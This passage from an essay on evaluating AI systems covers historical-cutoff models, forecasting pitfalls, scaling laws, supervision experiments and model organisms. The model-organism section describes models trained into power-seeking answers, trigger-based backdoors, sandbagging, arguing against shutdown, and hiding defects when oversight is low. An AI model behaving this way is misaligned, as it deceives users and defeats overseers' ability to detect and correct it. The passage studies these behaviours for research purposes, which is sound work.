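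The company could measure how its own assistant's predictions about itself differ from its behaviour. It might choose 200 situations that it can stage, ask the assistant what it would do in each, and then stage them all. If the assistant predicts that it will warn the customer in 196 cases but does so in only 150, its predictions about itself are too favourable, at least for situations the company can stage. Applying the same correction to the assistant's prediction about the self-copying machine would be an inference by similarity.

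### Models that know only the past

A tester can also use an invention that already exists, if the model has never read about it. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 should be a future technology to this model. The patent describes something that engineers could build, unlike a mock-up of a self-copying machine.

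Telling a modern model to ignore everything after 1930 does not work well, though it would be cheaper. Language models cannot reliably tell which parts of their knowledge come from after a given date, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026). *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found no evidence that prompting leading models to write as people from the past produces convincing results.

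Levine and colleagues tested talkie-style models on computer programming, a technology from after their time. They showed the models a few Python functions and had them write new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem. The models solved some problems, and larger ones solved more, but every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. One prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

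Models of the same design that learned from web pages did far better at programming, as expected given how much code web pages contain. On general tests, talkie also did worse than a modern model of the same design on knowledge questions, but removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that badly scanned text and a different mix of subjects explain the rest. A historical model may therefore fail to understand a helicopter because its training text was poor, even if its modern counterpart could understand an equally unfamiliar machine.

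Other developers have used more recent cutoff dates. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces Polish models of this kind, describes TiMaGPT, a series of twelve small English models whose training texts end in different years between 2011 and 2022. Testers can describe the same invention to models whose texts end one, five and ten years before it appeared, and see how much the gap in time matters.

### Leaks from later years

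Historical models are useful for this only if they contain no information about later events. Levine and colleagues call them free of contamination by construction, but also report leaks. An earlier version of talkie could name laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed as president in the 1930s, and the 13-billion-parameter version has some information about the Second World War and the United Nations.

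Later knowledge can get into the training data through a wrong date in a library catalogue or a new preface to an old book. Modern software for reading scanned pages also sometimes inserts modern facts. Levine and colleagues used Claude models to help train talkie to hold conversations, and after this training an earlier version answered in the list format typical of modern chatbots.

Leaks make the model's predictions hard to interpret. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie predicted that in 2026 steamships would take ten days to travel between London and New York. It also predicted that a second world war was unlikely, though it cited old hatreds in Europe as a danger. Since the model has learned some facts about that war, this second answer is not purely a forecast from 1930. The answer also shows that a model can learn leaked facts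 without using them in every relevant answer, so a few wrong predictions do not prove that its training text was clean.

Researchers look for leaks of later information by measuring surprise, or how improbable a model rates descriptions of dated events. Levine and colleagues tested nearly 5,000 events from the New York Times. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. But *Lüshi-1840* (2026), about a classical Chinese model trained on texts up to 1840, found that surprise also rose for later years in models with other end dates, even one whose training data included the test text. A rise therefore does not show that a model's training data stops at the intended date.

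Direct questions provide clearer evidence of a leak. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) asks historical models about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, and treats correct answers about events after a model's end date as a sign of a leak. This method can miss leaks, because a correct answer about an earlier event may come from a modern account of it.

### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known test of this kind. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports his proposal to train an AI system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis would consider a system that succeeded to be artificial general intelligence.

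Early attempts at similar tests have mostly failed. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on a Nature article, describes Machina Mirabilis, a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. Hla gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and hoped it would arrive at quantum mechanics or relativity. It once suggested that light breaks up into separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta, but it usually produced plausible phrases in the style of its sources and made no progress.

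The same report describes an experiment in which Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model data on many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about the orbits, but it produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system.

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that such failures have a deeper cause. A language model could plausibly work out general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but in Zahavy's view it has no mechanism for inventing those assumptions when there is little data. The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released in November 2026, does not refute this, because a proof starts from accepted assumptions. The May 2026 AI refutation of an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős may be a better counterexample. Mullainathan called it real conceptual progress because the AI had introduced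 some small new abstractions.

The failures of historical models are weak support for Zahavy's view because these models are small. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which is far behind the leading systems of 2026. A system that fails the 1911 test might have succeeded with more text from the same period, but the amount of that text is fixed.

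### Discoveries chosen with hindsight

People who design these tests know which discoveries were possible. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that a person in a closed lift cannot tell gravity from acceleration, so much of what the model needs would be in its training text. Hla's model had training text that ended earlier, and Hla supplied the lift example in a prompt. In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) take the view that AI systems in physics most lack the ability to ask the right question or find the right principle. A tester who picks the puzzle and supplies the lift example has already done part of this for the model.

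The selection also leaves out every discovery that people have not yet made. A model that rediscovers half of a list of famous inventions might find a smaller share of the inventions still to come, since some of those may be much harder.

Hindsight makes grading easier too. A reader who knows about light quanta notices the remark about separate pulses among pages of failed guesses, but a physicist in 1900 would have had no reason to single it out. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, give a formula for this problem. They consider claims that a model's training data make plausible without settling them. If γ is the average chance that such a claim from the model is true, weighted by how often the model makes it, then

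expected discoveries / expected false claims = γ / (1 − γ).

When γ is 0.2, the model makes four false claims for every discovery. A fair test has to count all five claims, because someone using the model on an open problem would have to check each one.

Uzunoglu and colleagues avoided some of these problems by using less famous recent results. They trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects. A proposal counted as a discovery only if it exactly matched a test answer from after the model's knowledge cutoff. Models made more discoveries when more of the facts in their training data appeared exactly once. A low score on the 1911 test could therefore be partly due to how often old books repeat one another.

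*SciGame* (2026) has 20 groups of tasks based on classical laws and 24 based on papers from April to September 2026. Models attempt the tasks with no observations, with a fixed set of observations, or with experiments they choose themselves. If a model finds a law without any observations, it is probably remembering the law or guessing it from general knowledge. Comparing the three conditions helps to separate recall and guessing from discovery.

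### Forecasts of events that have already happened

Forecasting tests a model on real future events, but the results take months or years to arrive. Researchers often use backtesting instead, giving a model information up to a past date and asking it about later events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains why backtesting scores can mislead.

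The choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose a time traveller from 2035 asks whether people will find alien life before 2040 and promises to grade the reply immediately. The answer must be yes, because in 2035 nobody could yet know that it was no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier dataset, and at least 10% in another, gave away their answers in this way. Questions that a model writes from old news articles can also reveal the answer by including details that nobody would have thought to ask about beforehand. One was whether someone would find a body in a rubbish bin on a particular block of a Detroit street.

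Search engines can also leak information about later events, even when results are limited to earlier dates. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to dates before December 2018, and the city's virology institute featured prominently, although it became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic. Even if the pages were old, their ranking reflected what people cared about later. Stated knowledge cutoffs are unreliable too. A version of GPT-4o that normally gave its cutoff as October 2023 correctly gave the date of a mid-November meeting when the researchers told it that its cutoff was November. This may have been a lucky guess, because in October newspapers had already discussed a possible meeting.

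Even without leaks, the best forecaster may not get the best score. A common measure is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. Suppose every question in a test depends on the same election, which either party is equally likely to win. A model that correctly answers 0.5 each time scores 0.25. A model that gives one party a 100% chance scores either 0 or 1, for an average of 0.5. But if ten models each pick a party at random and give it a 100% chance, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one gets a perfect score and comes first.

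Average Brier scores also reflect little of a forecaster's skill at predicting rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test in which half the events have a 50% chance and half have a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but has no skill on the others, scoring 0.25 on them, averages about 0.125. A second forecaster who has no skill on the rare events but scores 0.15 on the others averages about 0.10 and appears better. The first forecaster could be far more useful to a company worried about unlikely disasters.

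### Forecasts of events that have not happened

A model cannot already know the answers to questions about events that have not happened yet. Metaculus' *FutureEval* scores AI models on such questions as the outcomes become known. Developers also enter their own forecasting bots in tournaments, where professional forecasters answer some of the same questions. A typical question is how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter.

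In Metaculus's summer 2026 comparison, which used questions from May to August, a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (Ben Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, December 2026). The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it had been 20 points. On ForecastBench, another live test, AI models had probably matched superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) by 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

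Such results rank forecasters but do not measure how good they are in absolute terms. Alexander points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise. Paleka and colleagues note that a system can also match the human crowd without any insight of its own by looking up the current odds on a prediction market. They suggest showing every system the odds and measuring how much it improves on them.

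The results also concern events only months away, so they are good evidence about the next quarter's car deliveries but much weaker evidence about whether anyone will build a self-copying machine by 2040. Better forecasts could help an overseer estimate how likely a customer is ever to upload such a design, but they would not show what the assistant would do with it.

### Checking forecasts against each other

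Some forecasting errors can be detected before the event happens. If a forecaster's probabilities for an event and its negation do not add up to 1, at least one of them is wrong. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) uses this and nine other rules of probability to test forecasts that nobody can grade yet.

Suppose a model gives a 0.5 chance that someone will build a self-copying machine by 2040 and, when asked separately, a 0.6 chance that nobody will. If it has to trade on these probabilities, it should be willing to buy a ticket that pays $1 if someone builds the machine for $0.50, and a ticket that pays $1 if nobody does for $0.60. A trader who sells it both tickets receives $1.10 and will have to pay out exactly $1, making $0.10 whatever happens.

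Paleka and colleagues measure the size of the error by the profit that a trader could guarantee against a market whose prices move with each trade. If a is the forecast for the event and b the forecast for its negation, the profit is

V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

If a model gives an event a 0.5 chance of happening and a 0.6 chance of not happening, the penalty V is −2 ln(0.447 + 0.548), or about 0.01, the level at which a pair counts as a failure. The sum of 0.89 and 0.01 also differs from 1 by 0.1, but V for that pair is about 0.057. The larger penalty makes sense because an event with a 0.89 chance of happening has a 0.11 chance of not happening, eleven times the 0.01 the model gave.

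OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the negation check on 58% of pairs based on questions from forecasting websites. Across the models tested, those with less consistent forecasts usually had worse Brier scores. The link was strongest for the rule that the chance of P, times the chance of Q if P happens, must equal the chance of both. On the website questions, violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score. For the negation check, the correlation was 0.60 on the website questions and −0.36 on questions written from news articles, where more consistent models tended to forecast slightly worse.

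A failed check proves that at least one forecast is wrong, but not which one. The true chance of a self-copying machine by 2040 could be 0.5, 0.4 or something else. Passing proves even less, since a model that answers 0.5 to everything always passes the negation check. Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that corrects its answers to make them consistent. It did better on the checks it corrected for, but not reliably better on other checks or at predicting what happened.

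Consistency checks are therefore most useful for finding bad forecasts early. Anyone can now run the 3,000 checks that Paleka and colleagues released on questions whose answers will be known by 2028. The engineering company could run similar checks on its assistant's predictions of how the assistant would behave. If the assistant gives a 0.9 chance that it would warn a customer about the self-copying machine and a 0.3 chance that it would not, the company knows not to rely on those numbers, because they add up to more than 1. Answers of 0.9 and 0.1 would pass the check, but the prediction could still be wrong, and the assistant might help to build the machine.

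## What do smaller models and easier tasks show about larger models and harder ones?

A scenario can also be impossible to run because the AI system in it does not exist yet. Suppose the engineering company plans to train a new assistant with 10,000 times as much computation as any model it has trained before. Before paying for the training, the company wants to know what the assistant will be able to do, but it has only small models to test. A second problem may arise after training if the assistant does work that nobody at the company can grade.

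### Predicting a model's loss

Developers forecast what a large model will do by training a series of small ones in the same way, measuring each and extending the trend. The most regular trends are in the loss. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. If it assigns probability p to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −log p. Its overall loss is the average over many tokens, and a lower loss means better predictions.

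A scaling law is a formula that relates the loss to the amount of computation, the number of parameters or the amount of training data. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses the form

L(C) = aCᵇ + c,

where C is the computation spent on training. Developers choose a, b and c to fit the small models. Since b is negative, the first term shrinks as C grows. The last term, c, is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computation, because no model can predict text perfectly.

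Suppose the company trains three small models and gets the first three losses in this table, which lists each model's computation as a multiple of the smallest model's.

| Computation | Loss | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | measured |
| 100 | 3.0 | measured |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | measured |
| 1,000,000 | 2.25 | forecast |
| 100,000,000 | 2.125 | forecast |

The first hundredfold increase in computation (C) lowers the loss (L) by 1.0 and the second by 0.5. If each further hundredfold increase lowers it by half as much as the one before, the law is L = 2C^(−0.15) + 2, and the planned assistant should have a loss of about 2.13. Real curves can be flatter. Kube-dojo's *The Scaling Laws* describes a well-known fit from 2020 in which the loss was proportional to C^(−0.05), so ten times as much computation lowered it by about 11%.

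Suppose the company tuned its third model badly and measured 2.55 instead of 2.5. The same calculation gives a forecast of 2.26. The error of 0.05 in one small model causes an error of 0.13 in the forecast for the large one, and raises the estimate of c from 2 to about 2.18.

OpenAI extrapolated about as far for GPT-4. Shortly after training began, it fitted the formula to models that had used at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's computation, and accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code. Later forecasts have also been accurate. Marin, a group that trains models in the open, registered a forecast for the largest model in its Delphi series before training it. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the forecast used 1/300 of the model's computation and was within 0.2% of the final loss. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) refitted 221 older training runs of models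 with up to 4 billion parameters, and predicted the losses of larger models with an average error of 1.34%.

These forecasts assume that the small models and the large one lie on the same curve, which requires the developer to train them all about equally well. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that small models are harder to train well because they are much more sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model. When the researchers tried only four combinations of settings per model size, they saw no scaling law. With 256 combinations, they found an accurate one, even though the models had only 4 to 34 million parameters. It held for models about ten times larger, but beyond that, laws fitted to different samples of runs gave very different predictions.

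Mistakes in extrapolating from small models have been expensive. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded from small models that developers should increase the number of parameters much faster than the amount of data. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow at the same rate. Several large models built in between had too little training data because their developers followed the earlier advice.

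### From loss to ability

The company's customers don't care about loss. They want to know whether the assistant can check a gearbox. OpenAI therefore also forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models with at most 1/1,000 of its computation. It assumed that

−average of log(pass rate) = αC^(−k),

where the pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem, and α and k are positive constants. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training finished. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The others were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

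The logarithm of zero is undefined, so OpenAI could include only problems that every model solved at least once in many attempts. The method worked for problems that small models occasionally solve, but it could not have predicted when a model would first solve a problem that all the smaller ones always fail. Producing a working design for a self-copying machine is presumably such a problem.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, which means that extending the smaller models' scores cannot predict it. A year later, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that these sudden jumps in ability might be a mirage caused by how researchers score answers, an objection that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts only if all ten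 are right. A model that gets each token right half the time scores 0.1%, while one that gets 80% right scores 11% and one that gets 95% right scores 60%. Accuracy per token may improve steadily while the score seems to jump from almost zero.

A sudden jump in a score is easier to forecast if the steady improvement underneath it can be measured. The jump can still be dangerous. If an assistant designs a machine with ten parts and gets nine right, the machine may not run at all, so what matters for safety is when the assistant first gets all ten right. A smooth measure also doesn't always predict the score. For multiple-choice questions, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty to the probability a model assigns to the wrong answers. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.3 will choose it if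 the three wrong answers have 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2, but not if one of them has 0.4.

Chance can also affect a model's abilities, because developers start each training run from different random numbers. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many models on addition and tested them on longer sums than they had seen. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that did well on the longer sums and one that did badly. Someone who trained only one model at each size could therefore see either a sudden jump or a smooth rise, depending on which group each model fell into. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared ten training runs at each of several sizes on a simple repetition task. Some of the smallest models never learned the task, but all ten did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, though at different points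 in training.

If the company tests one small model and finds that it lacks an ability, the result may be due to chance in that training run. Training several models of each size would make the test more reliable, but nobody trains a leading model ten times, so some uncertainty about the large model would remain.

### How often the smooth law fails

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined an earlier study of 46 common language tasks to see how accuracy changed as loss fell. Accuracy followed a smooth, predictable curve on only 18 of them, or 39%. On some of the other 28, larger models did worse, or improved up to a point and then got worse. On others, accuracy jumped suddenly, was very noisy or showed no trend.

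The result for a task could also change with the details of the experiment. On a test of common sense, accuracy rose and fell in one study but followed a smooth law in another, which used different models and a different number of answer choices. The 39% therefore depends partly on how the experiments were done, and it might be higher with better methods. But it still shows that a developer can't assume a smooth law holds for a new task without checking.

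Predicting ability from loss also assumes that models with equal loss have equal abilities. Lourie, Cho and colleagues report good evidence for this when the models were trained on the same data, even if their designs differ. The assumption fails when the data change. An engineering company would probably add new engineering texts to the data for a new assistant, so its old measurements would be a poor guide to the new assistant's abilities.

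Small models that score zero are a separate obstacle, and in November 2026 van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way around it. They make each problem easier by revealing part of a worked solution, so that even small models get some answers right. Let C be the logarithm (to base 10) of the training computation and H the share of the solution that the model sees. A simplified version of their law is

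accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The full version adds a floor and a ceiling. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Because C and H are added, hints and extra computation are interchangeable at a fixed rate. If β₁ is 1.5 and β₂ is 6, half a solution adds 3 to the sum, and so does a hundredfold increase in computation. If a small model scores 30% when given half the solution, the formula would then predict that a model with 100 times the computation will score 30% with no help.

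The method did much better than extrapolating from ordinary scores. For the Delphi series, van Adrichem and colleagues used a version in which a stronger model that can see the solution influences the small model's choice of words. They used models trained with at most 10²⁰ arithmetic operations to forecast how one trained with 10²³ would score on school mathematics problems. Their forecast was within 3 percentage points of the true score, 25.9%, while ordinary extrapolation was 13 points too low. In another series, ordinary extrapolation from two small models gave a forecast near 100% for a model that scored 12%, while the forecast using hints was off by 3 points. Across three mathematics and expert-knowledge tests, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

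Luck in training also affects these forecasts. When the researchers used only the original Delphi run at each size instead of averaging several, their average forecast error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. They also had only one series of models built for this kind of study, and they have not tried the method on safety tests. More fundamentally, the method works only if someone knows the solution. The company could use hints to forecast whether its next assistant will design a good gearbox, but it can't do this for a self-copying machine because it has no worked solution to take hints from.

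Progress in methods can also make forecasts wrong. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the best scores that models with a given amount of pretraining computation reach after all later training. They fitted the estimates to earlier generations of models and checked them on later ones. The estimates stayed reliable on four of six tests. In mathematical reasoning, the best scores kept rising, so a forecast from older models would have been too low.

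Researchers have had more success predicting when an ability will appear during a single training run. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) studied induction heads, parts of a language model that continue patterns from earlier in the text. An earlier change inside the model predicted when they would form, with a correlation of 0.977 and a median warning of 975 training steps. But this is one simple ability whose mechanism researchers already understand well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable leaps in ability are, and cannot yet tell whether new methods will make these leaps easier to forecast.

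### More computation for each answer

A trained model can also do more when it has longer to work. Someone who doubts that the assistant could invent a self-copying machine in a year of computing, but cannot pay for that year, therefore has to extrapolate from shorter runs.

The simplest case is repeated attempts at the same problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. This formula applies to each problem separately, and using an average success rate gives the wrong answer when some problems are harder than others. Suppose a test has two problems, which the assistant solves in 10% and 0.1% of attempts. Within 100 attempts, it will almost certainly solve the first but has only a 9.5% chance of solving the second, so the expected share of problems solved is about 55%. Putting the average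 success rate of about 5% into the formula would give 99%.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, avoid this by estimating how difficulty varies across the whole set of problems. They also make most of their attempts on the hardest problems, since results on the easy ones are almost no help in predicting success at large k. When checked against 10,000 recorded attempts per problem, their forecasts were at least as accurate as those of earlier methods in every case they tested. They assume that the chance of success stays fixed from one attempt to the next. This is reasonable when someone keeps asking the same question, but it is false for an agent that learns from its failed designs.

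McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much a larger token budget helps agents that work in one long session. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, they tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and allowed far more tokens than usual. On a set of only 12 very hard mathematics problems, increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, scores rose by 11.9 points between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. On a medical benchmark, a budget hundreds of times larger than usual added 0.3 points.

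Testing with a small token budget can therefore understate a model's ability by a lot or hardly at all, and the tester has to find out which. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a large effect in cybersecurity. It measures a model by the length of the tasks it completes 80% of the time, where length is the working time a skilled human would need. One recent model managed tasks of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 4 hours with 50 million.

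AISI also found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows with the time a human would need, which might let testers estimate how many tokens a very long task would take. But AISI's figures are not quite consistent. It reports a power law with an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0, so a task 60 times longer should need about 18 to 60 times as many tokens. Yet its examples are thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for a one-hour task, an increase closer to a thousandfold. Until this discrepancy is explained, it would be unwise to use the relation to estimate how many tokens a year of work would need.

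Assuming that a rising curve will keep its slope is equally risky. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. They kept improving, but the gain from each tenfold increase in tokens peaked and then shrank, and eventually starting several fresh sessions worked better than continuing a long one. Extrapolating from the steep early part of the curve would overestimate later performance.

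A flat curve can also mislead. AISI expected an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens on its simulated attacks on computer networks. In McFadyen and colleagues' data, a later version levelled off on one of these attacks before that point, but it had already completed a high share of the steps and had little room to improve. AISI still lists as an open question whether runs that use little compute can predict the results of runs that use much more.

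### Sandwiching

Once the larger assistant exists, the company needs a way to supervise it on work that none of its engineers can judge, such as the four hundred pages of changes to the self-copying machine. The company cannot test a supervision method on those pages, because nobody could tell whether it had worked.

Sandwiching, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, tests methods of supervising AI on questions where somebody can check the answers. The experimenters choose questions on which the model knows more than a group of non-experts but less than a group of experts. The non-experts use the supervision method being tested to try to get good answers out of the model, without outside help. The experts take no part until the end, when they grade the answers. At an engineering company, for example, the sales staff could supervise an AI assistant as it designs a pump, and the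 engineers would then check the design.

Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran a simple version in 2022. People chatted with an unreliable model while answering exam questions and questions about long passages they had too little time to read. They did substantially better than the model alone, and better than people without the model.

To apply such a result to the four hundred pages, the company has to assume that a method that helps sales staff supervise an assistant that knows more than they do will also help engineers supervise one that knows more than anyone. This is partly plausible, since spotting contradictions and asking for sources don't require expertise. But the sales staff are dealing with a subject that people already understand. They can look for a textbook, and the model learned from thousands of correct pump designs. There are no such textbooks or designs for a machine that no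 engineer understands. As models overtake experts in more fields, it also gets harder to find test questions that anyone can still grade. Debates between models and interactive proofs are other ways to let a weaker judge check a stronger system.

### Weak-to-strong training

Experiments with people are slow, so Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the people with a small model in 2023. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes their procedure, which trains three models:

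1. The weak supervisor is a small model trained on correct answers.
2. The strong student is a large model trained on the weak supervisor's answers, mistakes included.
3. The strong ceiling is the same large model trained on correct answers.

The question is how much of its potential the student reaches in spite of its poor teacher. The measure is the performance gap recovered,

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

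If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%, then PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. PGR would be 0 if the student copied the supervisor exactly, and 1 if it ignored all the supervisor's mistakes. The measure becomes unreliable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small. With a supervisor at 78%, a student at 79% and a ceiling at 80%, PGR is 0.5, but a one-point error in the student's score would change it to 0 or 1.

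Burns and colleagues found that students usually did better than their supervisors. On language tasks, GPT-4 learned from a GPT-2-level model and reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5 when the training also rewarded it for confidence in its own answers. Students did much worse at predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, usually recovering only about a tenth of the gap. Of the tasks tested, this one is the closest to how companies train assistants.

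Two findings make the method look more fragile. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the researchers altered the pictures the supervisor had to label, so that they were unlike those it had learned from. For 11 of 19 kinds of alteration, the student did worse than its supervisor, so PGR was negative. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), which tests a different training method, found larger gains when the two models were close in size than when a model of 1.5 billion parameters supervised one of 7 billion. Gains were also larger when a model of 3 billion parameters supervised one of 7 billion than when one of 1.5 billion supervised one of 3 billion, so a large student is not a disadvantage in itself. Both results are discouraging for supervising a superhuman system, where the gap is wide and the work unfamiliar.

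The method assumes that the strong model already has the right concept and that the labels only need to indicate which concept to use. A strong model trained on a lot of text about bridges may have the concept of a safe bridge, and may learn "approve safe bridges" from labels that are right 80% of the time. It could also learn "approve what the supervisor approves". A small model's errors as supervisor may be fairly haphazard and hard for the strong model to predict. Human errors are more systematic, and a language model has been trained on enough human writing to predict many of them. The strong model may therefore learn to copy human supervisors more easily than small models, which would make the experiments too optimistic.

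Nobody can calculate PGR in the target scenario, because measuring the ceiling requires correct answers that aren't available. The company could measure PGR on pumps and gearboxes, but it would then have to argue that four hundred pages of changes to an unfamiliar machine share whatever features of those cases made the training work.

### Training on easy problems

In easy-to-hard generalisation, the labels are correct but cover only the easy part of the subject. The company's engineers might grade the assistant's work on single parts, where they can be sure of their judgement, and hope the assistant becomes equally careful with whole machines.

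In 2024, Peter Hase and colleagues trained language models on easy questions, such as school science, and tested them on hard ones at college level. The models often did nearly as well as models trained on hard questions. One reason may be that hard questions are more difficult to label correctly, so the easy training data contain fewer mistakes.

The result depends on the easy and hard problems requiring the same skill, as science questions at two levels probably do. But grading single parts never shows the assistant what can go wrong between them, and the danger of a self-copying machine comes from what its parts do together. The hard questions in the experiments also had known answers. The experiments are therefore good evidence about problems that are hard for a student and easy for a professor, but they included no problems that are too hard for everyone.

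### Model organisms

The methods so far use a small or early model as it is. Researchers can also deliberately give a model a flaw that present models may not have, so that they can study it. Such a model is called a model organism, much like a mouse that biologists breed to have a particular disease.

In a well-known example published in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole and did not mention it. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of these questions, it gave harmful or power-seeking answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

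Two comparisons helped identify the cause. Training on secure code had no such effect, so further training on code was not enough to explain it. Training on the same insecure code also had no such effect when the users said they needed it for a computer security class. Since the code was identical, the intention implied by the answers seems to be what spread to other subjects. In another version, the model wrote insecure code only when a certain trigger was present. It gave bad answers to the other questions about half the time with the trigger and less than 0.1% of the time without it.

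*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) builds five other model organisms, with narrower flaws, from a model with 8 billion parameters. One stops after 25% to 60% of a list of tasks, another argues against shutting down AI systems, and a third leaves out a risk that the user has mentioned. They do so only when their instructions suggest that oversight is low. Each has a control model trained on the same requests but always with good answers. If a detection tool flags both, it is detecting the extra training rather than the flaw.

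A planted flaw may differ from one that arises in ordinary training, an objection that also applies to the tests of latent adversarial training. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites some evidence for this from Szablewski and colleagues, who found that conclusions about organisms' internal workings depended strongly and unpredictably on the training recipe. If two ways of planting the same flaw give different results, there is little reason to expect either to match a flaw that arises in ordinary training.

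Researchers who use organisms reply that natural flaws are worse to experiment on. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) points out that the truth about a natural flaw is often unknown and other influences are difficult to control. If an auditor finds nothing wrong with an ordinary model, nobody can tell whether the auditor missed something. Researchers can tell with an organism because they know what flaw they built into it.

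The reply explains why organisms are useful, but it does not show that they are realistic. A better response is to plant the flaw less directly. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* trains one model only on conversations in which a user gives a correct answer and the model agrees, then checks whether it also agrees with wrong answers. If it does, the model has generalised the flaw from harmless examples. *How to train your model organism* proposes checking whether an organism's activations and written reasoning still look natural, and training for this along with the flaw. Both steps make organisms more like ordinary models, although an organism can look natural and still have a flaw that works differently from one that arose naturally.

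I think model organisms are most useful to the company as a test of its auditors. It could train one copy of its assistant to hide defects from customers when nobody is checking, train another to answer the same requests honestly, and ask the auditors which is which. If they can't tell, their clean report on the real assistant is very weak evidence that it is honest. Success would show only that they can find one flaw of a kind that somebody thought to plant.

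## When can a proof replace a computation that is too expensive to run?

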